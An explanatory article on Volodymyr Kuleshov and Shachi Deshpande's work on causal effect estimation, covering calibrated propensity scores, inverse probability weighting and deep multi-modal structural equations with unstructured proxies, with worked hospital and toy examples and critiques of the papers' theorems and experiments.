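# Volodymyr Kuleshov's work on calibrated propensity scores and causal effect estimation

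## Estimating treatment effects from observational data, and why the probabilities matter

Volodymyr Kuleshov is a computer scientist at Cornell University. Part of his research is on causal effect estimation, which here means estimating how a treatment affects an outcome from records in which nobody assigned the treatment at random. The treatment may be a drug, a smaller school class or a genetic variant. Most of this work is in two papers whose first author is his doctoral student Shachi Deshpande. *Deep Multi-Modal Structural Equations For Causal Effect Estimation With Unstructured Proxies* (Deshpande, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses images, text and other raw data to correct for unrecorded causes. In *Calibrated and Conformal Propensity Scores for Causal Effect Estimation*, Deshpande and Kuleshov (2023) argue that a model predicting who receives a treatment must output calibrated probabilities,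 so that about 20% of the people it gives a 20% chance of treatment actually receive it.

### Confounding and the average treatment effect

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with a disease, 500 mild cases and 500 severe. Doctors give a new drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Among mild patients, 90% recover with the drug and 80% without it. Among severe patients, 40% recover with it and 30% without. The drug therefore raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points in both groups. But only 250 of the 500 treated patients recover, compared with 350 of the 500 untreated, so anyone who looks only at these totals may well conclude that the drug does harm.

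Severity is a confounder here because it influences both whether patients get the treatment and their outcome. Drug researchers call this confounding by indication. *The Challenges and Opportunities of Pharmacoepidemiology in Bone Diseases* notes that clinicians prescribe partly according to how ill the patient is.

To say what the right answer would be, statisticians give each patient two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ with the treatment and $Y(0)$ without it. Only one of the two ever happens. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean difference between them over the whole population:

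$$\tau = E[Y(1) - Y(0)].$$

In the hospital it is 0.10, while the raw comparison gives −0.20.

Recovering $\tau$ from records requires assumptions, including no hidden confounding, which means that among patients with the same recorded characteristics $X$ (the covariates), treatment is independent of the potential outcomes. If the hospital never recorded severity, or anything that reveals it, reweighting its records cannot recover the 0.10. Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, call this a strong assumption and note that even experts may disagree about whether a given study meets it. The data cannot show whether it holds, because checking it would require each patient's unobserved potential outcome.

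Overlap is the other main assumption. Every kind of patient must have some chance of treatment and some chance of going without. Had the doctors given the drug to every severe patient, the records would hold no information on how severe patients fare without it. (There is also a technical condition that one patient's treatment does not change another's outcome, which would fail for a vaccine.)

The propensity score is the probability of treatment given the covariates, $e(X) = P(T=1 \mid X)$, where $T$ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. Overlap means the score is strictly between 0 and 1. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin showed in 1983 that if adjusting for all of $X$ removes the confounding, then adjusting for the propensity score alone does too. When $X$ is a genome or a photograph, this replaces a very large number of variables with a single number.

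### Weighting by the inverse of a probability

Inverse probability weighting (IPTW) uses the propensity score directly. Each patient counts in proportion to one over the probability of the treatment that he or she actually received. With $Q(x)$ for a model's estimate of the propensity score, the estimate of the ATE over $n$ patients is

$$\hat\tau_{\text{IPTW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{t_i y_i}{Q(x_i)} - \frac{(1-t_i)\,y_i}{1-Q(x_i)}\right).$$

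In the hospital, a mild patient has a 0.2 chance of getting the drug, so each mild patient who gets it counts five times, standing in for four others who did not. Each treated severe patient counts 1.25 times. The weighted recovery rate is 0.65 with the drug and 0.55 without it, which gives the correct difference of 0.10.

Now suppose the model is slightly off, and outputs 0.1 instead of 0.2 for mild patients but is right about the severe ones. Each treated mild patient then counts ten times instead of five. The weighted recovery rate under the drug becomes an impossible 110%, and the estimated effect is 0.59, almost six times the true effect.

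Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the bias that shows where the damage comes from. Writing $\mu_1(X)$ and $\mu_0(X)$ for the mean outcomes with and without treatment, it is

$$E\left[\{e(X)-Q(X)\}\left\{\frac{\mu_1(X)}{Q(X)}+\frac{\mu_0(X)}{1-Q(X)}\right\}\right].$$

The bias depends on the error in the propensity score divided by the estimated score, so underestimating a small probability biases the estimate more than overestimating it by the same amount. For the mild patients, an output of 0.1 shifts the estimate by +0.49, while an output of 0.3, which is equally far from the true probability, would shift it by −0.21.

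Analysts can limit this by dividing each group's weighted total by the sum of its weights instead of by $n$, which Zhang and colleagues describe as generally more stable. This rules out recovery rates above 100%, and in the example it lowers the estimate from 0.59 to 0.20, still twice the true effect. Analysts can also use trimming, which caps or discards extreme scores or weights. *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure* (2026), for instance, excludes patients whose scores fall below the 1st percentile in the treated group or above the 99th in the control group.

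Augmented weighting (AIPW) adds a second model, $f(x,t)$, that predicts the outcome from the covariates and the treatment. It starts from the predicted effect and uses the weights only to correct the prediction errors:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{AIPW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i,1)-f(x_i,0)+\frac{t_i\,(y_i-f(x_i,1))}{Q(x_i)}-\frac{(1-t_i)\,(y_i-f(x_i,0))}{1-Q(x_i)}\right].$$

If the outcome model is right, its errors average out to zero within each group of patients, so wrong weights don't bias the result. The hospital's estimate is then 0.10 even with the faulty propensity of 0.1. If the propensity model is right, the corrections make up for a bad outcome model. Even one that predicts a 60% recovery rate for everyone, drug or no drug, still leads to 0.10. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because only one of the two models has to be right. But with the 60% model and the faulty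 propensity together, the estimate is 0.26. In real studies both models are usually somewhat wrong, so the quality of the probabilities still matters.

### Calibration, accuracy and sharpness

A propensity model $Q$ is calibrated if, among all units to which it gives the probability $p$, a fraction $p$ is in fact treated:

$$P(T=1 \mid Q(X)=p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Miscalibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), finds the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed share of treated units, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of units in it. For the faulty hospital model, the gap is 0.1 for the mild half and zero for the severe half, so the ECE is only 0.05, despite the nearly sixfold error in the estimated effect. The ECE counts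 a gap of 0.1 the same near 0 as near 0.5, but a gap near 0 can change the IPTW weights much more.

The term "calibrated" has another meaning in this literature. Zhang and colleagues use "calibrated propensity score weighting" to mean choosing weights that balance the covariates between treated and untreated groups.

Calibration also differs from accuracy. Below are four possible models for the hospital, each with its accuracy (the share of patients whose treatment it predicts correctly, taking the likelier option), Brier score, ECE and IPTW estimate. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual treatment, coded 0 or 1, and lower is better.

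| Output for mild / severe patients | Correct guesses | Brier score | ECE | IPTW estimate (truth: 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.8 (true propensities) | 80% | 0.160 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 / 0.8 | 80% | 0.165 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 / 0.99 | 80% | 0.196 | 0.19 | 5.84 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 | −0.20 |

The model with outputs of 0.01 and 0.99 classifies exactly as well as the true propensities, but it leads to an estimated effect of 5.84 on an outcome that cannot exceed 1, because a few patients each get a weight of 100. Real models easily become overconfident in this way. A flexible neural network can keep lowering its training loss by pushing its probabilities towards 0 and 1 long after its classifications are correct. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats every covariate as separate evidence, counts the same evidence more than once when covariates are correlated. Even logistic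 regression, the standard choice for propensity scores, is not calibrated in general.

The constant model in the last row has the opposite fault. Half of all patients get the drug, so a flat 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but it lacks sharpness, the tendency of predictions to lie close to 0 or 1, and it reproduces the misleading raw comparison of −0.20. Statisticians can split the Brier score and other proper losses (losses that are lowest on average when the forecast equals the true probability) into a calibration error, minus sharpness, plus a part that no model can remove. Forecasters therefore want calibration and as much sharpness as possible, but seeking sharpness requires care with propensity scores. If a calibrated model's outputs were all 0 or 1, the covariates would determine treatment completely, leaving no overlap between treated and untreated patients and so nothing to compare.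 The goal is to estimate the true propensity, even when it is far from 0 or 1.

The table also suggests why ordinary model selection may not help. The overconfident model has a better Brier score than the constant model (0.196 versus 0.250) but produces far worse weights.

### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects the probabilities of a trained model without retraining it. The analyst sets part of the data aside, trains the propensity model on the rest, and records the model's output and the actual treatment status for each held-out unit. The analyst then fits a second, much simpler model $R$ that maps outputs to observed treatment frequencies, and uses $R(Q(x))$ instead of $Q(x)$ in the weights. This step uses held-out data because an overfitted model looks better calibrated on its training set than it really is. When data are scarce, the analyst can use cross-validation so that every unit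 is held out at some point.

There are two common choices for $R$. Platt scaling, or logistic recalibration, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters,

$$R(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}},$$

where $s$ is the model's raw score, for example the logarithm of the predicted odds. For the overconfident hospital model the best fit is about $a = 0.30$ and $b = 0$, which turns 0.01 back into 0.2 and 0.99 into 0.8 and restores the correct estimate. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. It lines the units up by score, merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed treatment rate falls as the score rises, and outputs the rate in each merged group. With enough data it can follow a curve of any increasing shape.

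That freedom makes isotonic regression prone to overfitting, and Deshpande and Kuleshov prefer the logistic version when the calibration set is small, for example under 1,000 points. Isotonic regression can also produce infinite weights, because it outputs exactly zero if the lowest group contains no treated units, and a treated unit may later fall in that group.

Neither method can separate patients who received the same score from the original model, so the constant model is still constant after recalibration and gives the same wrong answer.

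### Calibration in Kuleshov's other research

ML Anthology's page *Kuleshov, Volodymyr* lists 57 publications, and the recent ones are mostly about diffusion models and language models. The list also includes papers on calibration from 2015 onwards, and his causal work draws on several of them.

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, extended Platt's approach from yes-or-no predictions to continuous quantities. The propensity work uses the same method of fitting a one-dimensional map on top of an unchanged model. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a calibrated model gives correct average values for any function of the quantity it predicts, and concluded that calibration matters more than sharpness for an agent that plans with a learned model of its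 environment. Kuleshov and Deshpande (2021; conference version 2022), in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, treated recalibration as estimating a distribution in very few dimensions, which stays easy no matter how many covariates the original model uses.

*Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization* (Deshpande and Kuleshov, 2021; published 2024) used cross-validation to recalibrate on very small datasets. Bayesian optimization is a way to find the best input to a function in few trials when each evaluation takes a lot of resources. *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov, 2023; published 2025) required that recalibration barely reduce accuracy, even when an adversary picks the data. The propensity paper has the same requirement for the milder case of independent draws from one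 population.

The 2019 result only partly applies here, however, because it covers averages of the variable that the model predicts. A propensity model predicts treatment, while IPTW averages outcomes, which can differ widely among patients with the same score. The constant hospital model is calibrated but still gives an effect estimate with the wrong sign.

### Genome-wide association studies

Both causal papers use genetics as a main test. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) estimates the effect of each of many genetic variants on a trait such as blood pressure. The variants are mostly SNPs, single positions in the genome where individuals differ. The standard analysis regresses the trait on one SNP at a time, using the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of the variant that each individual carries, so each SNP is in turn the treatment. Shared ancestry is the confounder, because relatives and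 members of the same population share many variants and also have similar traits for other reasons. *Population structure in genetic studies* (Sul, Martin and Eskin, 2018) shows how severe this confounding can be, using 32 classical laboratory strains of mice and 6 strains descended from wild mice. The laboratory strains are much heavier, so every SNP that happens to separate the two groups correlates with body weight, and a plain regression on 140,000 SNPs marks nearly half of them as significant. The usual correction is a linear mixed model (LMM), which adds a random effect for each individual and lets these effects correlate according to how closely the individuals are related. Datasets rarely record ancestry directly. Deshpande and Kuleshov assume that the rest of the genome contains enough information about it, and use all the other SNPs as covariates for the one under study. For plants,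 where both climate and ancestry differ between regions, Deshpande, Wang and colleagues also use historical weather records.

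## The 2022 paper: images, text and other raw data as proxies for hidden confounders

Suppose the hospital never recorded severity but kept a scan and the doctor's notes for every patient. Both reflect how ill the patient was, so they can serve as proxies, which are recorded variables that carry indirect information about a hidden confounder. Deshpande and colleagues give the example of smoking and heart disease. Smokers may also be more sedentary, which itself harms the heart. Few datasets record how sedentary people are, but raw readings from wearable sensors could separate active people from inactive ones. Their model, deep multi-modal structural equations (DMSE), treats the raw data as proxies for a latent confounder, one that the analyst never sees and has to infer.

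### How the model works

DMSE describes how a patient's whole record could arise from a latent vector $z$:

$$z\sim N(0,I),\qquad x_j\sim p(x_j\mid z),\qquad t\sim \text{Bernoulli}(\pi(z)),\qquad y\sim p(y\mid z,t).$$

The $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are the different types of data, such as a scan and a note, and $\pi(z)$ is the probability of treatment. Neural networks compute the parameters of each distribution from $z$. Once $z$ is fixed, the data types do not influence each other, the treatment or the outcome. That is reasonable for the pixels of a photograph, but less so for a scan that the doctor looks at before choosing the treatment. (An extended version allows recorded variables that affect treatment and outcome directly.)

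Training looks for network weights that make the observed records probable. The exact probability of a record requires an integral over every possible $z$, which is infeasible, so training maximizes a lower bound on its logarithm, the evidence lower bound:

$$E_{q}\Big[\sum_j \log p(x_j\mid z)+\log p(t\mid z)+\log p(y\mid z,t)\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,t,y)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q$ is a distribution over $z$ that separate inference networks estimate from the record. The first part is high when values of $z$ drawn from $q$ reproduce the record well. The second part measures how far $q$ is from the standard Gaussian and penalizes large distances.

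Each data type has its own inference network, or expert, which outputs a Gaussian guess for $z$, and one more expert handles treatment and outcome. DMSE multiplies these guesses by the prior $p(z)$. A product of Gaussians is also Gaussian, up to scaling. Its precision (one over the variance) is the sum of their precisions, and its mean is the precision-weighted average of their means. If the prior has mean 0 and precision 1, the scan's expert has mean 2 and precision 1, and the note's expert has mean 3 and precision 2, the product has mean 2 and variance 0.25. If the note is missing, the analyst leaves its expert out and gets a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. To prepare the experts for missing data, training also computes the bound for each data type alone and for a few random subsets.

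To estimate an effect, the analyst infers $z$ from the proxies alone, sets $t$ to 1 and then to 0, and averages the predicted outcomes over $z$:

$$p(y\mid x,do(t))=\int p(y\mid t,z)\,p(z\mid x)\,dz.$$

Averaging the difference over all patients gives the ATE. Deep Gaussian structural equations (DGSE), a simpler version for a single type of proxy, uses one inference network for the whole record.

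### Why adjusting for a proxy is not enough

A small artificial example shows what the latent variable is for. The confounder $z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The proxy $x$ is 1 with probability 0.3 if $z=1$ and 0.1 if $z=0$, and the probability of treatment is 0.4 if $z=1$ and 0.2 if $z=0$. The outcome is 1 if exactly one of $t$ and $z$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. Treatment therefore raises the outcome by 1 for half the population and lowers it by 1 for the other half, so the true ATE is 0.

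An analyst who takes $x$ for the confounder, and who knows the probability of treatment given $x$ perfectly, will find the following:

| | $x=1$ (20% of units) | $x=0$ (80% of units) |
|---|---|---|
| Share with $z=1$ | 75% | 43.75% |
| True propensity given $x$ | 0.35 | 0.2875 |
| Mean outcome, treated | 0.143 | 0.391 |
| Mean outcome, untreated | 0.692 | 0.368 |
| Difference | −0.549 | 0.023 |

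The weighted average of the differences is $0.2\times(-0.549)+0.8\times 0.023\approx-0.092$. IPTW with perfect propensities converges to the same number. The unadjusted comparison gives −0.095, so adjusting for $x$ removes almost none of the confounding.

Deshpande and colleagues drew 3,000 units from this distribution and fitted the models to 80% of them. In a second version, they replaced $x$ with a picture of a handwritten 0 or 1. On the training data, DGSE's average error was 0.062 (standard error 0.012) with the binary $x$ and 0.068 (0.018) with the picture. IPTW's error was 0.090 (0.005) with the binary $x$, almost exactly its theoretical limit, and 5.050 (0.607) with the picture.

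The picture holds the same information as $x$, and the correct propensities are far from 0 and 1, so neither hidden confounding nor poor overlap can explain an error of 5. Kuleshov and his coauthors traced it to the propensity network, which was still accurate but output badly miscalibrated probabilities close to 0 and 1. The error was this large partly because the estimate used the basic form of IPTW. Dividing by the sum of the weights would have kept it to at most 1. Deshpande and Kuleshov returned to this example in 2024 with recalibrated propensities.

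DGSE's advantage with the binary $x$ is much smaller, about two standard errors, and its estimate is still not close to zero. The other baselines look poorly fitted. For example, AIPW should also approach an error of 0.092 with the binary $x$, but its reported error is 0.442.

### What the two theorems require

Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper shows that DMSE and DGSE recover the true effects from any subset of the data types if they represent the true joint distribution of $x$, $t$, $y$ and $z$. The short proof uses the fact that averaging over $z$ gives the true effects if $z$ accounts for all the confounding. Because $z$ is unobserved, no amount of data can confirm that the models represent the true joint distribution.

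In the toy example, a fitted DGSE in which $z$ is a copy of $x$ would reproduce the observed distribution of $x$, $t$ and $y$ perfectly and give an ATE of −0.092. The true model fits the same data equally well, but its ATE is 0. A larger sample would not help to choose between them.

Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald (2026), in *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable*, prove that one proxy is enough if the analyst knows how it arises from the confounder and if distinct distributions of the confounder always lead to distinct distributions of the proxy. In the toy example, 10% of the treated units with outcome 1 have $x=1$. An analyst who knows how often $x=1$ occurs for each value of $z$ can conclude that all of these units have $z=0$, because 10% is the rate for $z=0$. The same reasoning gives the distribution of $z$ in the other three groups, and therefore the correct ATE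 of 0. For a photograph or a clinical note, though, it is hard to see how anyone would know the distribution of the raw data given the confounder. Vollmer and colleagues also have a version of their method that estimates unknown parameters of the noise distribution, but they give no guarantee for it.

Theorem 2 replaces this knowledge with more proxies. It covers linear models with three proxies that are independent given $z$, each of which must depend on $z$ through a matrix of rank $\dim(z)$, so that no part of the confounder is invisible to it. With a one-dimensional $z$ of variance 1 and proxies $x_k=b_kz+\text{noise}$, the covariance of any two proxies is the product of their coefficients, so

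$$b_1^2=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_3)}{\mathrm{Cov}(x_2,x_3)}.$$

Once $b_1$ is known, dividing $\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,t)$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,y)$ by it gives the covariances of the unseen $z$ with treatment and outcome, and the effect is

$$\tau=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(t,y)-\mathrm{Cov}(z,t)\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)-\mathrm{Cov}(z,t)^2}.$$

The sign of $b_1$ remains unknown, but it cancels. The method extends 2014 work by Manabu Kuroki and Judea Pearl. *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (2025) describes the wider family of such techniques, which recover the full distribution of hidden and observed variables up to the labels of the hidden values.

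This is a real identification result, but it is far from how DMSE works in practice, because the networks are non-linear and none of the main experiments has three separate types of data. The statement of the result also has a problem. The treatment is binary, but a linear function of a Gaussian $z$ will sometimes fall outside 0 to 1, so it cannot strictly be a probability.

A later result does not require linear proxies. In *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning*, Saha, Bates and Shah (2026) show that three or more conditionally independent proxies identify the effect when the confounder has finitely many values, under further conditions on the proxies and on the treatment and outcome models. The population is then a mixture of hidden groups, which the proxies can be used to separate. In the toy example, three independent copies of $x$ would be enough.

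### Rissanen and Marttinen's criticism

In *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation* (2021), Rissanen and Marttinen tested whether models of this kind approach the correct effect as the data grow. They studied the causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE), proposed by Christos Louizos and colleagues in 2017, which has the same basic structure as DGSE. CEVAE came with a theorem much like Theorem 1, and Rissanen and Marttinen pointed out that such models cannot, strictly speaking, recover the full joint distribution.

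Some of their results were positive. With linear Gaussian data, a linear CEVAE with a one-dimensional $z$ provably finds the correct effect if training reaches the global optimum, and larger networks also seemed to converge to it. When the true confounder was binary and the latent variable Gaussian, however, the estimates were reasonable but never converged to the true effect. The toy example above has the same mismatch.

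A second failure is more worrying for images. Rissanen and Marttinen took two proxies and added an exact copy of each. A model that can reconstruct the proxies can also reconstruct the copies, so reconstructing the proxies counts double in the training objective. They proved that the objective can then grow without limit while $z$ becomes a representation of the proxies, so that adjusting for $z$ amounts to adjusting for the proxies directly. Near-copies had the same effect in simulations. Neighbouring pixels are much like near-copies, and they expected similar trouble with any complicated proxy.

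Giving the proxies less weight in the objective can help. With image proxies generated from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, the estimates at full weight did not settle even after 500 passes through the data. They were almost exactly right at a weight of 0.05 and somewhat off at 0.1 and 0.01. In a real study the true effect is unknown, so there is no obvious way to pick the weight. DMSE's experiments similarly compressed the image features so that they would not outweigh the single numbers $t$ and $y$.

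Deshpande and colleagues cite this work and concede that deep learning approaches can never guarantee that they recover causal effects. They say failure could come from imperfect optimization, too little data, networks that are not expressive enough or approximate inference. They point to successes elsewhere, especially in genetics, and conclude that validation must be empirical. This reply is incomplete, because the copied-$x$ model would still fit perfectly with unlimited data, ideal networks and exact inference. Empirical validation also needs a known true effect, so it can only show that a method works where the confounding resembles the confounding in the test.

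### The experiments

The remaining tests have known effects. The table gives the average errors, with standard errors in brackets, and the gap between the two versions divided by the standard error of that gap. A ratio below about 2 is consistent with chance. The calculation treats the two averages as independent. The methods probably ran on the same simulated datasets, so a paired comparison might be more precise, but the published figures don't allow one.

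| Test | Comparison | Errors | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | Attribute kept vs dropped | 0.487 (0.078) vs 0.620 (0.158) | 0.8 |
| IHDP | Photograph vs attribute dropped | 0.575 (0.130) vs 0.620 (0.158) | 0.2 |
| IHDP, half the images missing | DMSE vs DGSE | 0.627 (0.094) vs 1.080 (0.337) | 1.3 |
| STAR, half the images missing | DMSE vs DGSE | 33.7 (1.9) vs 60.2 (4.8) | 5.1 |
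| Simulated human GWAS | Two data types vs one | 0.30 (0.06) vs 0.60 (0.09) | 2.8 |
| Simulated human GWAS | Two data types vs LMM | 0.30 (0.06) vs 0.44 (0.06) | 1.6 |
| Simulated human GWAS | One data type vs LMM | 0.60 (0.09) vs 0.44 (0.06) | 1.5 |
| Plant GWAS | DMSE method vs PCA | 0.049 (0.022) vs 0.097 (0.019) | 1.7 |

IHDP is a standard benchmark based on a programme for premature infants, with simulated outcomes. Kuleshov and his co-authors kept 9 of its 25 attributes, then replaced one of these, the baby's gender, with features from a photograph of a child. As expected, the average error was lowest with gender included, higher with the photograph in its place, and highest with neither, but all three differences are within the noise. The averages exclude 6 of the 100 simulated datasets, in which including gender had made the estimates much worse. This exclusion favours the version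 with all nine attributes.

STAR was a randomized experiment on class size in Tennessee. To create confounding, the researchers removed 80% of the white students in small classes. When half the photographs were missing at random, DMSE skipped the image expert, while DGSE received a vector of zeros in place of the image. DMSE's advantage on STAR is the clearest result in the table. But zeros are a crude way to fill in missing data, so the result is good evidence that the product of experts works better than filling in zeros, and little evidence about hidden confounding.

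The GWAS tests used a simpler procedure than the full DMSE model. It first extracted a latent $z$ from the proxies and then regressed the trait on $z$ and the SNPs, much as standard GWAS methods do. In the simulated human study, the confounder was membership in one of three groups, and the error was the sum of the absolute errors over ten SNPs. Adding a simulated physiological time series to the genetic data halved the error, a larger drop than noise would explain. But the formula for the time series gives each group its own fixed curve, with no noise, so the time series reveals the confounder completely, which few real proxies do. With genetic data alone, the method did no better than the LMM, which could not use the time series.

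The plant study used genomes of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed, and treated the GDP of the country where each plant grew as the trait. No plant gene influences national GDP, so any apparent effect comes from confounding, and the error is the share of the variation in GDP ($R^2$) that the estimated effects predict. An uncorrected linear model had an error of 0.665, and the LMM did worse, at 0.804. The paper's method had an error of 0.049 with genomes and weather records together. Principal component analysis (PCA), which summarizes the data in a few linear combinations, did nearly as well at 0.097. With genomes alone, the paper's method had an error of 0.068 (0.029), so the weather records added little. The design is a clever check for false positives, but it cannot show whether the correction preserves real effects, because a method that shrank every genetic effect to zero would get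 a perfect score.

### Later work on high-dimensional proxies

Some later researchers adjust for the raw data directly, which works if the proxy nearly determines the confounder. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Dawoud and El-Shamy (2025) simulated 2,000 freelancers whose hidden ability influenced both whether they took a training course and what they earned. Numerical features of their profile texts explained 85% of the variation in ability. The true effect of the course was \$557 a month. The estimate was \$1,156 without adjustment and \$866 after adjusting for ordinary covariates. Adding the text lowered it to \$615 with a neural network and \$690 with decision trees. Tuning brought the neural network's bias below 1%, but the bias averaged about 8% across ten random seeds.

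Rich proxies can also make propensity scores too extreme. In simulations in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025), the share of scores that needed capping rose rapidly with the number of text features, because redundant features made the treated and untreated groups look more different than they were. IPTW had a similar problem in the toy example when a picture replaced a single number.

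Other authors keep the latent variable but state their assumptions more openly. Morimura, Oka and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Variable Modeling for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, get an unbiased estimate if their model of the hidden factor's distribution is correct. Fang and Liang (2026), in *Stochastic Neural Networks for Causal Inference with Missing Confounders*, cite the 2021 criticism and prove that the effect is unique within a restricted class of sparse neural networks. Both results depend on the true model being in, or close to, the assumed class.

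Jung (2026), in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding*, drops the latent variable. The method divides the proxy into blocks, for example regions of an X-ray, and holds one out. It learns a short summary of the other blocks and the covariates, chosen so that the held-out block no longer helps to predict treatment once the summary is known. The held-out block also reflects severity, so if the summary missed some of the severity that drives treatment, that block should still help to predict who was treated. The analyst then adjusts for the summary with AIPW.

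This gives the analyst a way to check the data, which DMSE lacks, but the method still needs assumptions that the data can't confirm. The held-out block must be independent of treatment given the confounder and the other blocks, and it must reflect every difference in the confounder that affects the outcome. If nobody knows which blocks qualify, the method tries many splits and takes the most common answer, which is correct only if the valid splits form the largest group that agrees. Jung bounds the bias when the balance is imperfect, but the bound contains an unobservable factor.

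In simulations with a true effect of 1, the method's average error was 0.019 when the proxies were pictures of three-dimensional scenes, compared with 0.29 for a neural network that adjusted for all the pixels. But a separately trained network had already converted each picture into the correct number, so the test is weak evidence that the method can find a confounder in raw images. With chest X-rays on which the treatment had left a mark, the errors were 0.14 to 0.15, compared with 0.26 to 0.27 for the network that used the whole image. CEVAE, which Jung ran on numerical proxies, got worse as the proxies' dimension grew.

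## The 2023–2024 argument that propensity scores must be calibrated

In the 2022 picture experiment, a network that predicted treatment accurately still ruined the IPTW estimate, because its probabilities were too close to 0 and 1. Deshpande and Kuleshov then made a general case for calibration in *Calibrated Propensity Scores for Causal Effect Estimation*, first posted in June 2023. That year they also presented *Calibrated Propensities for Causal Effect Estimation* at a workshop at ICML, a large machine learning conference. The final version, *Calibrated and Conformal Propensity Scores for Causal Effect Estimation*, appeared at the UAI conference in July 2024. By then the main text included a new result for AIPW and a new theorem that recalibration always tightens a bound on the error. A theorem on when calibration is enough had moved to the appendix, with the comment that its condition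 is strong in practice.

Conformal prediction usually means constructing sets of possible answers that contain the true one with a chosen frequency. The method here constructs no such sets, although the title includes the word "conformal." The word otherwise appears only in a short background section about comparing predicted and observed frequencies on held-out data.

### The algorithm

The method adds the recalibration step described earlier to ordinary propensity weighting. The analyst trains any propensity model $Q$, fits $R$ to its held-out predictions by minimizing a proper loss, and uses $R(Q(x))$ in IPTW or AIPW. The held-out predictions can come from a single split or from cross-validation, with one $R$ fitted to all of them. Rabenseifner, Klaassen and colleagues (2025) report that how analysts divide data between estimation and calibration critically affects the resulting estimators.

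Deshpande and Kuleshov prove that if $R$ can learn the true treatment frequency at each output of $Q$, the calibration error goes to zero as the calibration set grows, and in the limit the recalibrated model has no higher loss than the original. The best map can't be worse than the original because $R$ can leave $Q$ unchanged. Learning a frequency along one dimension is easy with enough data, and kernel density estimation provably does it. The guarantee doesn't cover a Platt curve in general, because a curve with only two parameters may not fit the true frequencies even with unlimited data. The experiments nevertheless use either a Platt-type curve or isotonic regression.

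### In what sense calibration is necessary

The first theorem is that for any miscalibrated model there is some outcome function that makes IPTW converge to the wrong effect. The proof constructs one using a score $q$ at which the share of units that receive the treatment is $r\neq q$. The outcome is zero for everyone except the treated units with that score, and it is scaled so that the true ATE is 1. IPTW then converges to $r/q$. In the hospital, the faulty model outputs 0.1 for mild patients, 20% of whom get the drug, so the estimate would be 2.

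This is a worst-case claim, and the actual outcome may not be one for which miscalibration does damage. Deshpande and Kuleshov point out that miscalibration at a given score does no harm if the outcome is zero for everyone with that score. The same construction also proves more than they use it for. Applied to one kind of patient instead of one score, it proves that any error in the propensity makes IPTW wrong for some outcome, even if the model is calibrated. So a model that must work for every outcome has to output the true propensities, and calibration is necessary only because the true propensities are calibrated.

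What calibration provides by itself is narrower. With $e(X)$ for the true propensity, it is equivalent to

$$E\left[\left(\frac{e(X)}{Q(X)}-1\right)h(Q(X))\right]=0\quad\text{for every function } h,$$

together with the same condition for the untreated. IPTW is therefore correct if the mean outcome with and without treatment depends on the covariates only through the score. It may be wrong if patients with the same score differ in both their outcomes and their true propensities.

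For AIPW, calibration matters only where the outcome model is wrong. If both models are wrong for the same group of patients, some true outcome function makes the estimate wrong. The published proof has a gap because it shows only that the average squared error of the individual effects is positive, but individual errors can cancel in the ATE. The claim is still true, because one can choose a true outcome function for which the outcome model is off by the same amount for everyone with the miscalibrated score, so the errors don't cancel.

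### Extreme scores and separability

If all true propensities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, so do all the outputs of a calibrated model. When a calibrated model outputs $q$ for a group of units, $q$ is the treated share of that group, which is the average of their true propensities. That average lies between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$ because each of the propensities does. In the hospital, where the true propensities are 0.2 and 0.8, no calibrated model can output 0.01.

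Deshpande and Kuleshov say this reduces variance and has an advantage over trimming, which requires a threshold. But the theorem concerns exact calibration, and a recalibrator fitted to a finite sample is only approximately calibrated. If 20 held-out patients each have a true propensity of 0.1, there is a 12% chance that none gets the treatment, and a recalibrator that copies the observed rate will then output 0. Deshpande and Kuleshov still trimmed at 0.01 after recalibrating in their image and genetics experiments.

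Calibration is also not sufficient, as the constant hospital model shows. That model lacks separability, the property that units with different true propensities get different scores. The theorem now in the appendix states that a model that is both separable and calibrated gives a consistent IPTW estimate. Under separability, units with the same score share one true propensity, and calibration makes the score equal to it, so the two conditions together mean that $Q=e$.

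The theorem is still useful because it distinguishes two steps. The original model has to separate units with different propensities, and recalibration then corrects the values. The paper suggests that an expressive network with high classification accuracy might achieve separability, but accuracy is weak evidence of it. Suppose half of the patients have a propensity of 0.05 and half 0.4. A model that outputs 0.225 for all of them is calibrated and classifies as well as the true propensities do, since "untreated" is the best guess for everyone. But it gives treated patients in the first half a weight of 4.4 instead of 20.

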